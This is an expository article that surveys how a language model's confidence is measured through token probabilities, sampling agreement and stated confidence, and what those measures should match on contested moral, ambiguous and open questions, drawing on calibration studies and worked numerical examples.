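# Stated, sampled and token-probability confidence of language models on contested questions

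## Three ways to read a model's confidence, and what makes a question contested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these programs to answer all sorts of questions, from a footballer's date of birth to whether a war was just. An answer is more useful if it comes with the model's confidence, a sign of how far to rely on it. Researchers get this confidence in three ways: they read the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is.

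When a question has a known answer, we can check all three kinds of confidence against an answer key. Many other questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them because the answer depends on values, the question is ambiguous, or the evidence does not yet settle it. A confidence of 70% on a contested question means little unless we specify what the 70% should match.

### How a model writes an answer

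A model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) give the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. The program may first draw "David", then draw "Fincher" based on the question plus "David". Training on a huge body of text brings the probabilities close to how often tokens follow one another in that text. Later training shifts them towards responses that people or automatic graders score highly.

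The user controls one more thing, the temperature $T$, which enters where scores $x_k$ become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If a model gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2, even though the model is the same.

### Token probability, sampling agreement and stated confidence

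Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, given the text before it. It is simplest with multiple choice. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, look at the place where the answer letter belongs, take the raw probability $r_k$ of each permitted letter, and rescale so that the letters alone sum to 1:

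$$p_k = \frac{r_k}{r_A + r_B + r_C + r_D}, \qquad c_{\text{token}} = \max_k p_k$$

Rescaling can change the confidence figure substantially. If A has a raw probability of 0.30, B has 0.10, and the other 0.60 is on spaces and the opening words of sentences, the rescaled confidence in A is 0.75. For a longer answer, the usual method multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The product shrinks quickly, so fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.00001. Researchers therefore often take the $n$th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens, which in this case gives 0.8. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this practice.

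Different wordings of one answer ("heads", "the coin landed on heads") split the probability between them. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the measured confidence also depends on where one reads the letter probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the letter probabilities at the first token do not measure the probability of the answer a reasoning model eventually gives.

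Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that give the same answer or mean the same thing. If option $k$ turns up $n_k$ times in $N$ tries,

$$c_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\max_k n_k}{N}$$

Terranova and colleagues use ten tries. Comparing free-text answers requires judging their meaning, so Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, measure a model's confidence in an answer as 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. They count "1961" and "August 4, 1961" as agreeing.

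The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the sampling settings. A temperature close to zero or a strict cut-off on which tokens the program may draw makes almost any model look certain. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no cut-off as the least arbitrary choice, since these settings reproduce the distribution the model learned. But they add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should track anything like a degree of belief.

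Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The literature calls it verbalized confidence. Its formula is trivial for one reply: a stated $s$ percent becomes $s/100$. But the number is itself a string of sampled tokens, and the same model may write 70 on one run and 85 on the next, so it is safer to ask $M$ times and average:

$$c_{\text{stated}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{s_m}{100}$$

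The models that Terranova and colleagues tested tended to give confidence scores in multiples of five. Phrases such as "probably" have to be converted to numbers, and readers disagree on the conversion. When the same researchers asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various hedges conveyed, Japanese speakers rated high-certainty phrases lower than the others did.

The measures overlap somewhat. In one common method, researchers show the model a proposed answer and read the probability of the token "True". Keeling and Street group this kind of method with output probabilities, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists it among the ways a model states its confidence.

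A fourth kind of output, the stated distribution, will come up often. The model estimates what percentage of a group of people would choose each possible answer, as a list $q_1, \dots, q_K$ that sums to 100. The same format can also express the chances of different outcomes, as in an example from *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026), where the model gives tomorrow an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain. A reader can tell only from the wording of the request whether the percentages describe people or the weather.

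These measures may not all estimate the same hidden quantity, so there may be no single signal for a model's words to match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimators of inner confidence to identical stretches of reasoning from seven models, and the estimators gave different results for how faithfully the models had expressed their uncertainty. Terranova and colleagues found that the measures diverge even on factual multiple-choice questions.

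### Scoring confidence

For each answer, most standard metrics need a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

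$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 answers at 60% and gets 26 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

AUROC is the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting ten points from all of them doesn't change it. A model with a respectable AUROC may still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 was wrong 25% of the time, and reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also discarded 52% of the correct ones.

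The Brier score is the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true frequencies. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the three metrics with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.24, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

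Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one answer and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish entropy, which belongs to a question, from confidence, which belongs to one particular answer. Entropy is the only one of the four metrics that works without an answer key, but it doesn't measure quality, since a model can put all its weight on a bad answer.

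### What the figure should match

A contested question has no label $y_i$, so researchers have often used the majority vote of human judges instead. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier could then reproduce the human votes exactly and still have a high ECE. If 55 of 100 judges chose A, such a classifier would give A a probability of 0.55. Its top choice would always match the majority, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its confidence would be lower wherever judges disagreed, and ECE counts that difference as error. On a dataset of sentence pairs chosen because judges disagreed about them, this classifier had an ECE of 0.25, while an ordinary trained classifier that matched the majority only 74% of the time had an ECE of 0.14.

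So the label has to give way to something else. This is the target, meaning whatever the confidence figure ought to match, and there are four main candidates:

- the chance that the answer is true;
- the share of people, or of experts, who agree with it;
- the chance of a later outcome that will show who was right;
- the model's own stability, meaning the chance that it would answer the same way again.

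For factual questions, Yona and colleagues argue that a model's stated confidence should reflect how stable its answers are, so that "I am confident" tells the user the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They explicitly exclude contested claims. The approach is appealing because it is feasible, since stated confidence has to match the model's internal state but doesn't have to track whether the answer is correct.

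Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, think this confuses choosing the best answer with reporting its probability. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, anyone who wants to guess correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time. A model that aims at the best answer should do the same, so its token probability for "heads" should be near 1 and its repeated answers should all agree. Neither number is 0.7, even though the model is working as it should. Wagner and Abend say a user who wants the 0.7 should ask for it, because the accurate response is then to report a probability. They concede that the probabilities current models report are often poorly calibrated.

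The coin argument seems right about what token probabilities mean, so we can't assume that they *must* equal the chance of being right. They could still carry information about truth, and on factual questions they plainly carry some.

### Three kinds of contested question

The first kind of contested question depends on values or taste. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* gives a standard example: Bob says that aubergines are tasty, Margaret says they are not, and neither seems to be making an error. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement and dispute whether it is possible. The argument against it is that if aubergines are tasty, Margaret is wrong, and if they are not, Bob is. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* sets out an argument like this and rejects one of its premises, which leads to a form of relativism.

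The dispute matters for confidence because it decides whether the first target, the chance of being true, exists. If there is no fact about aubergines, a percentage can match only the share of people who agree or the model's stability, and no later event will settle the question. Moral questions are harder to place, since many philosophers hold that they have true answers. On that view, 60% confidence in a moral claim makes sense as a chance of being true, although there is no answer key to test it against.

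The second kind consists of ambiguous cases on which careful judges differ. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a content moderator settles on emotional harm, some posts will be borderline.

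A model's answers can vary even when a question isn't contested in the sense used here. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) separates three such cases. The question may leave out necessary information, as in "What is the capital of this country?", which the user can fix by naming the country. The model may lack the knowledge to answer. Or the question may have several correct answers, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The sentence pairs that Baan and colleagues used are closer to contested questions. Each pair has 100 votes, collected under strict guidelines, on whether one sentence follows from the other, and the disagreement is too persistent for carelessness to explain.

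The natural target for such cases is the share of judges who choose each label, and Baan and colleagues define calibration that way, item by item. Wagner and Abend object that the proportion of people who choose an answer is not the probability that it is correct. In their example, 10% of adults say that the Earth is flat, but a model with access to the science should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance. The objection is decisive there because the shape of the Earth does not depend on what people believe. It is much weaker when the question is whether a borderline remark is "harmful", because it is hard to say what the correct answer would be beyond the considered judgement of people who use the word. For such questions, the share of judges may be the best target available, with stability as the fallback.

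The third kind is the open question, which has an answer that nobody knows yet. Examples are whether a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment, and whether a drug now in trials will beat the existing treatment. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from randomness from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Tomorrow's temperature is an example of the first type, because weather is partly random. The seventh decimal of the square root of 2 is an example of the second, because the digit is known to be 5 but GPT-4o mini answered 6. Open research questions often involve the second type, except that no person has the missing knowledge either. Forecasts usually involve both types.

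All four targets can be used for open questions. Most users want the chance that the answer is true, and the chance of a later outcome is the version that people can eventually check. Until then, expert opinion can serve as a substitute, though the experts may all be wrong. Stability can always be measured, but by itself it isn't evidence that the answer is true.

Many real questions belong to more than one kind. Whether a city should ban cars from its center depends on how the ban would affect traffic, which is an open question, and on how much weight convenience deserves, which is a matter of values.

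### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger, with option A as "wrong" and option B as "not wrong". The figures in this example are invented. The model writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and then its letter, with a token probability of 0.99 on A. The experimenter repeats the whole process, including the reasoning, for a total of 20 runs, and 14 of the answers are A. When asked how sure it is of A, the model gives 60%. When asked how the public would answer, it predicts a 55 to 45 split in favor of A.

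| Reading | Figure for A | Question it answers | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.99 | Given this reasoning, how likely is the letter A to come next? | Redrawing the letter from the same text |
| Sampling agreement | 0.70 | Starting afresh, how often does the model end at A? | More repeated answers |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | How likely is A to be right, according to the model? | An answer key, if one exists |
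| Stated distribution | 0.55 | How many people would choose A? | A poll |

The entropies of the first two readings are far apart:

$$H(0.99,\,0.01) = -0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

$$H(0.70,\,0.30) = -0.70\log_2 0.70 - 0.30\log_2 0.30 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

The two figures suggest very different levels of confidence, but both can be accurate. The 0.99 is the probability of A after one finished line of reasoning, whereas the 0.70 is the share of A answers across 20 lines of reasoning. If 14 of those lead to A with a probability of 0.99 and the other six lead to B with the same probability, the average probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. With only 20 answers, the 0.70 is a rough estimate, and a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.48 to 0.85.

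The 60% and the 55% are also compatible. A person can think a moral view is somewhat more likely right than wrong while believing that the public is nearly evenly divided on it, and can firmly hold a view that most people reject.

Each of the four figures could still be wrong for a different reason. If a good poll found a split of 80 to 20, the stated distribution would be badly off, but the other three figures would be unaffected. Whether a difference between two figures is an error also depends on what they are meant to measure. If the 60% should report the model's own stability, as Yona and colleagues propose for factual answers, the model has slightly understated how settled it is. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between the confidence a reader takes from the words and the confidence found by sampling, so here it is 1 − |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.90. If the 60% is instead about whether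 breaking the promise is wrong, the ten-point difference is not an error.

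## How well the three measures agree on factual questions

We need to test whether the three measures agree on factual questions, because we can learn little about morality from a gap between them on moral questions if the same gap appears on factual ones. We might expect the measures to roughly agree about facts and differ only on opinions and dilemmas. If a model knows who directed *Fight Club*, for example, "David Fincher" should have a high token probability, appear in every repeated answer and come with a high stated confidence. Researchers often treat the measures as interchangeable, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) points out.

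Agreement could mean that two measures both predict which answers are correct (AUROC), that both are calibrated (ECE), or that they rise and fall together across questions. Rank correlation quantifies the last of these. It is 1 if the two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Two confidence measures can have the same calibration and AUROC and still be almost uncorrelated, as an invented example shows. A model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. One measure gives 0% to five of the ten wrong answers and 95% to everything else. A second measure gives 0% to the other five wrong answers and 95% to everything else. Both are almost perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 95 answers given 95% are right, and both have an AUROC of 0.75. But their rank correlation is about −0.05, because no answer gets 0% from both.

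### The findings up to 2024

In 2022, token probability looked like a good measure of confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters (numbers set during training). The probabilities that the largest models assigned to the answer letters matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with size. These models had been trained only to continue text. Versions with preference training, which uses judgements of which responses are better, looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

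*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for preference-trained models, the kind most people use, asking for a confidence level often worked better than using what the paper calls the model's conditional probability. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions by trivia enthusiasts, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for conditional probability. Many of the models didn't expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated conditional probability by drawing ten answers and taking the share that agreed. The paper therefore compares stated confidence with sampling agreement and doesn't directly test token probability. The advantage of stated confidence was mainly in calibration. When the researchers measured how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, sampling did slightly better for GPT-4 on TriviaQA and clearly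 better for Claude 1.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that agreement among sampled answers predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, whatever the question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, barely above chance, while agreement among five answers reached 0.927. The improvement was much smaller on professional law, from 0.522 to 0.656.

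The two results are compatible. Arithmetic slips tend to differ from run to run, so repeated answers expose them, whereas a factual error, such as the wrong nationality for a boxer, may recur every time. GPT-4's results on GSM8K also show why ECE can mislead. After reasoning step by step, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence didn't help identify the mistakes because it was the same for right and wrong answers.

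In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared token probability with stated confidence. They asked four models real Google search questions and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They then sorted the token probabilities into the same two categories, using a cut-off chosen on separate questions, and counted how often each measure matched the answer's correctness, with "certain" for a correct answer and "uncertain" for a wrong one. For ChatGPT, the token-based category matched 67% of the time and the stated one 53%. For Llama 2, they matched 73% and 45% of the time.

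These margins overstate how well token probability performs. Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched the answers' correctness 70% of the time. The token-based category, with its tuned cut-off, beat that by about two points. It improved more on the same trivial rule for ChatGPT, matching 67% of the time against 58%. The models' stated confidence did worse than the trivial rule in both cases, which is the firmer result.

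### Which measure finds the errors

More recent work doesn't produce a single ranking either. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.841 for token probability, 0.793 for similarity among five sampled answers, and 0.700 for a single stated confidence. On GSM8K, the AUROC for stated confidence fell to 0.548. Stated confidence there averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of the answers were right.

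Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse order in two much more capable models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. For each of 100 TriviaQA questions, they asked for an answer and a confidence together, then drew three more answers. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with the three extra answers.

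Sampling can't flag a mistake that the model makes consistently. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. One of these six errors was a false claim about where the ambulance originated.

This result is tentative. Three extra answers allow only four possible agreement scores, so many questions are tied. They also can't distinguish a fixed misconception from a strong tendency, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time will give it in all three tries about half the time. And with eight errors, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.125. The direction is the same in both models, which gives the result some support, but the exact figures could easily shift in a larger study.

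DeepSeek appeared to make 14 errors, but when Meyer and colleagues checked them by hand, four of the answers were correct. The automatic grader had rejected variants such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". They dropped another of the 14, a question on the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. So more than a third of this strong model's apparent errors came from the grading or the question. Grading errors can make a confident, correct answer look overconfident, and they matter more as real errors become rarer.

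### Calibration, and why it can look better than it is

Small models can be very poorly calibrated on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answering MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probability on the same questions. For Mistral 7B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.125 with token probability and 0.707 with stated confidence.

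On the easier benchmarks in the same study, the two measures usually had nearly equal ECE, or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Some of this apparent agreement probably arises because the tests are easy, since constant high confidence is enough for a low ECE on them.

Terranova and colleagues found a similar order across 23 open model variants of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by sampling and then stated percentages. Larger models were better calibrated. Instruction tuning, which trains a text-continuing model to follow requests, improved the calibration of stated confidence. It made token probability and sampling worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probability was no longer the best calibrated when the researchers removed the answer options. In a check on models of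 8 to 12 billion parameters, its ECE was 0.537, against 0.490 for verbal hedges converted to numbers, and both errors are very large.

The Brier score shows both how well calibrated a measure is and how informative it is, because it splits into parts. With $\bar{y}$ for the overall share of correct answers,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

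The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence. Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy, meaning the measure better separates right answers from wrong ones. The last term depends only on how many answers are right.

In the earlier ECE example, 48 of the 60 answers given at 90% confidence were right, as were 26 of the 40 given at 60%, so overall accuracy is 74%. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070, resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.1940. A forecaster who said 74% every time would score slightly better, at 0.1924, with perfect calibration but no resolution.

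Ghosh and colleagues applied this split in an audit of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They registered their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. The questions covered obscure and well-known facts as well as school and competition mathematics. Their third measure was a probe rather than token probability. The probe was a simple classifier that took the model's internal state before it started to answer as input, and was trained to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. All three measures were available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of these right.

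| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Sampling had a better Brier score than stated confidence because its resolution was twice as high, which outweighed its poorer calibration. A comparison by ECE alone would favor stated confidence. Always stating the overall accuracy would give a Brier score of about 0.202. Stated confidence scored 0.031 lower than that, and sampling 0.056 lower.

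The low ECE of stated confidence comes from calibrating the scores afterward. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 87% of cases. The table instead uses verbal labels converted to numbers and then calibrated, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task the calibrated confidence never exceeded 50%. Calibration moved the scores close to the average accuracy, which keeps ECE low, but such scores do little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

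### Agreement question by question

In the same audit, raw stated confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of only 0.086 across the test questions. After calibration within each combination of model and task, the correlation rose to 0.83, but this increase mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Calibration raises both scores on an easy task and lowers both on a hard one, so they correlate across tasks even if they have little in common within each one.

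Stated confidence didn't agree much with itself. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it in three ways:

- a number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

The minimum rank correlation for treating the three measures as one had been set at 0.60. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, −0.069 between the number and the choice, and 0.247 between the label and the choice.

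The third format can be used to check the first. A model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Models that had stated 90 or more should therefore always have answered, but they passed 27% of the time. This suggests that the stated number, the choice to answer or pass, or both had little to do with the odds of being right.

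Stated and token-probability confidence seem to agree especially poorly in small models. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) compared the probability of the chosen option letter with a verbal rating of certainty on five sets of common-sense and science questions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4 and from −0.14 to 0.15 for two small open models. It was zero on all five sets for the original GPT-3. Versions of GPT-3 with more training on instructions and human feedback fell between GPT-4 and these weaker models, which suggests that later training matters as well as size.

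Even GPT-4's token probability and stated certainty could differ sharply. When asked where you met your best friend since kindergarten, it chose "school" with a token probability of 0.99 and then rated its certainty at 0.20. These numbers may both be reasonable, since "school" is easily the best option on the list but nobody can know where a stranger met a friend.

A low correlation across single questions can exaggerate how much the measures disagree. If a model states 95% confidence for nearly everything, the ranking of its stated confidences is mostly ties and noise, which no other measure could match. Ni and colleagues found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.38 between the word "certain" and token probability. When they sorted the questions by token probability and averaged within ten groups, most of the correlations rose to 0.75 or more. Some rise was inevitable because averaging removes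 noise, but the result shows that the measures often share a broad trend, even though one is a poor guide to the other on any particular question.

### The same answer after different text

All these comparisons assume that an answer has a single token probability, whatever text precedes it. Kim and Kang tested that assumption in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, using four sets of factual questions, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. They then placed each answer after different pieces of text and measured its token probability again, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong unchanged.

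The same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 when the text before them was only the question and "Answer:", and 0.732 when it was the full original request, which asked for a guess and a probability. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence hadn't changed, and its AUROC of 0.702 was higher than token probability's after the bare question but lower after the full request.

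Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token probability from the ECE of stated confidence. After the bare question, the average size of this gap was 0.304, and changing the text moved it by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the corresponding averages were 0.145 and 0.189. Under either metric, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and statistical uncertainty was too small to explain this.

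So when one measure appears better calibrated than another, the prompt may be the main reason. But a bare question is a slightly odd prompt for measuring the probability of a short answer, because a chat model given no further instruction will often begin a full sentence. This lowers the probability that its first word is "Fincher" without making it any less confident in that answer. The study's follow-up fits this explanation, since most of the difference disappeared when the prompt asked for a short guess and did not mention confidence. Changing that prompt to the full request moved the ECE gap by 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, with no clear reversals. With multiple-choice questions, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average.

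Token probability seems informative only when the prompt is one under which the model would naturally give that kind of answer. Even then, what the prompt asks for can affect it. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, the probabilities of the option letters had an average ECE of 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 under one that also asked the model to state its confidence in words.

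Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang also supplied answers and had the model write only the probability. A correct answer got 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. Wording has a smaller effect on bigger models. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 but kept the answers fixed, confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

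### Combining the measures

Combining two weakly correlated measures should help if both are informative and they make different mistakes. In the example where each measure caught a different five errors, their average catches all ten and has an AUROC of 1.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tried this on three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, science and the humanities, all with answer keys. Their hybrid is a plain average of sampling agreement and the mean stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer:

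$$c_{\text{hybrid}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_{\text{sample}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_{\text{stated}}$$

The table gives AUROC by number of runs.

| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Hybrid, 2 runs | Hybrid, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

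Two runs of the hybrid beat eight runs of either measure alone. The hybrid does well with two runs because stated confidence ranks questions that agreement leaves tied. With two answers, agreement is either 0.5 or 1, so it sorts the questions into only two groups. With equal weights, a question with two matching answers scores 0.95 if stated confidence is 90% and 0.85 if it is 70%, while a question with two different answers and 90% stated confidence scores 0.70. Changing the weights made little difference.

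The two measures were least correlated when there were few runs, and less correlated in mathematics than elsewhere. Combining them helped most in these same conditions. They converged with more runs, which is some evidence that both reflect the same underlying uncertainty and that part of their disagreement on a single run is noise.

Stated confidence was generally strong, but in law it reached an AUROC of only 0.594 with eight runs, while agreement reached 0.668. The study measured only AUROC, so a good hybrid score can't be read as the probability that an answer is right.

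Combining measures has been less dependable in other studies, since a second measure helps only if it carries information about errors the first one misses. Hobelsberger and colleagues multiplied an uncertainty score from token probability by the dissimilarity among sampled answers. This gave the best or equal best AUROC on three of their four question sets, but on GSM8K it lowered the AUROC from 0.838 for token probability alone to 0.786. In Meyer and colleagues' study, averaging stated confidence and agreement raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.937 to 0.926, but neither change was statistically reliable. The largest drop was in Xiong and colleagues' study, where weighting GPT-4's sampled answers by their stated confidence cut the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.844 to 0.410.

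### How much agreement there is to lose

On factual questions, the three measures usually share some information about whether an answer is correct, and they often follow the same broad trend. But they use different scales, and the question-by-question correlations between stated confidence and the other two measures are mostly between 0 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 on moral dilemmas would therefore be within the usual range for factual questions. To show that contested questions reduce this agreement, a study has to ask the same model factual questions too, with the same prompt format and number of samples, and find closer agreement on those.

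It is hard to say how high that baseline is for the best current models, because the low correlations come from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and from models released in 2023 or earlier. Stated confidence has clearly become better at predicting correctness since then. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.700 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and about 0.95 for DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5. Measures that track correctness better should also agree more with each other. But the tests of the two newer models did not include token probabilities, and their sampling agreement was no better at finding errors than the small Llama's. The improvement in stated confidence may even have reduced the agreement between the measures.

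## Token probabilities when no single answer is settled

An answer key can show that a token probability of 0.8 was too high on a factual question, but contested questions have no answer key. We have to work out what the 0.8 means from how researchers obtain it and how the model was trained.

### From a prompt to a probability over letters

Take the earlier question of whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger, with A for "wrong" and B for "not wrong". The researcher writes out the question and the options and adds an instruction. *System1-Arena* (2026), which tests models on short decision questions, uses "Reply with the label of one option." For a chat model, the software adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and opens the reply. The model then processes the whole text once and computes a probability for every token that could come next.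 These probabilities are invented:

| Next token | Raw probability | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.21 | A |
| "A" after a space | 0.09 | A |
| "B" | 0.14 | B |
| "B" after a space | 0.06 | B |
| "It" | 0.30 | neither |
| All others | 0.20 | neither |

A letter with a space before it is a separate token, so the researcher adds the probabilities of each letter's variants and gets 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.60 and 0.40. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calls this sum the option mass and uses it to measure how completely a model complied with the format. In this example, half of all replies would begin with something other than A or B, and the 0.60 does not reflect what those replies would conclude.

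Summing the probabilities of an option's variants can change which option ranks first. In an example from the depression study, an option with two variants at 0.25 each ranks above an option with a single variant at 0.40, though a program that always writes the most probable token would write the 0.40 variant.

Commercial services usually return log-probabilities, $\ell = \ln p$, and only for the most probable tokens. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked models to place their view of a moral dilemma on a scale from 1 to 7 and computed

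$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{\ell_j}}$$

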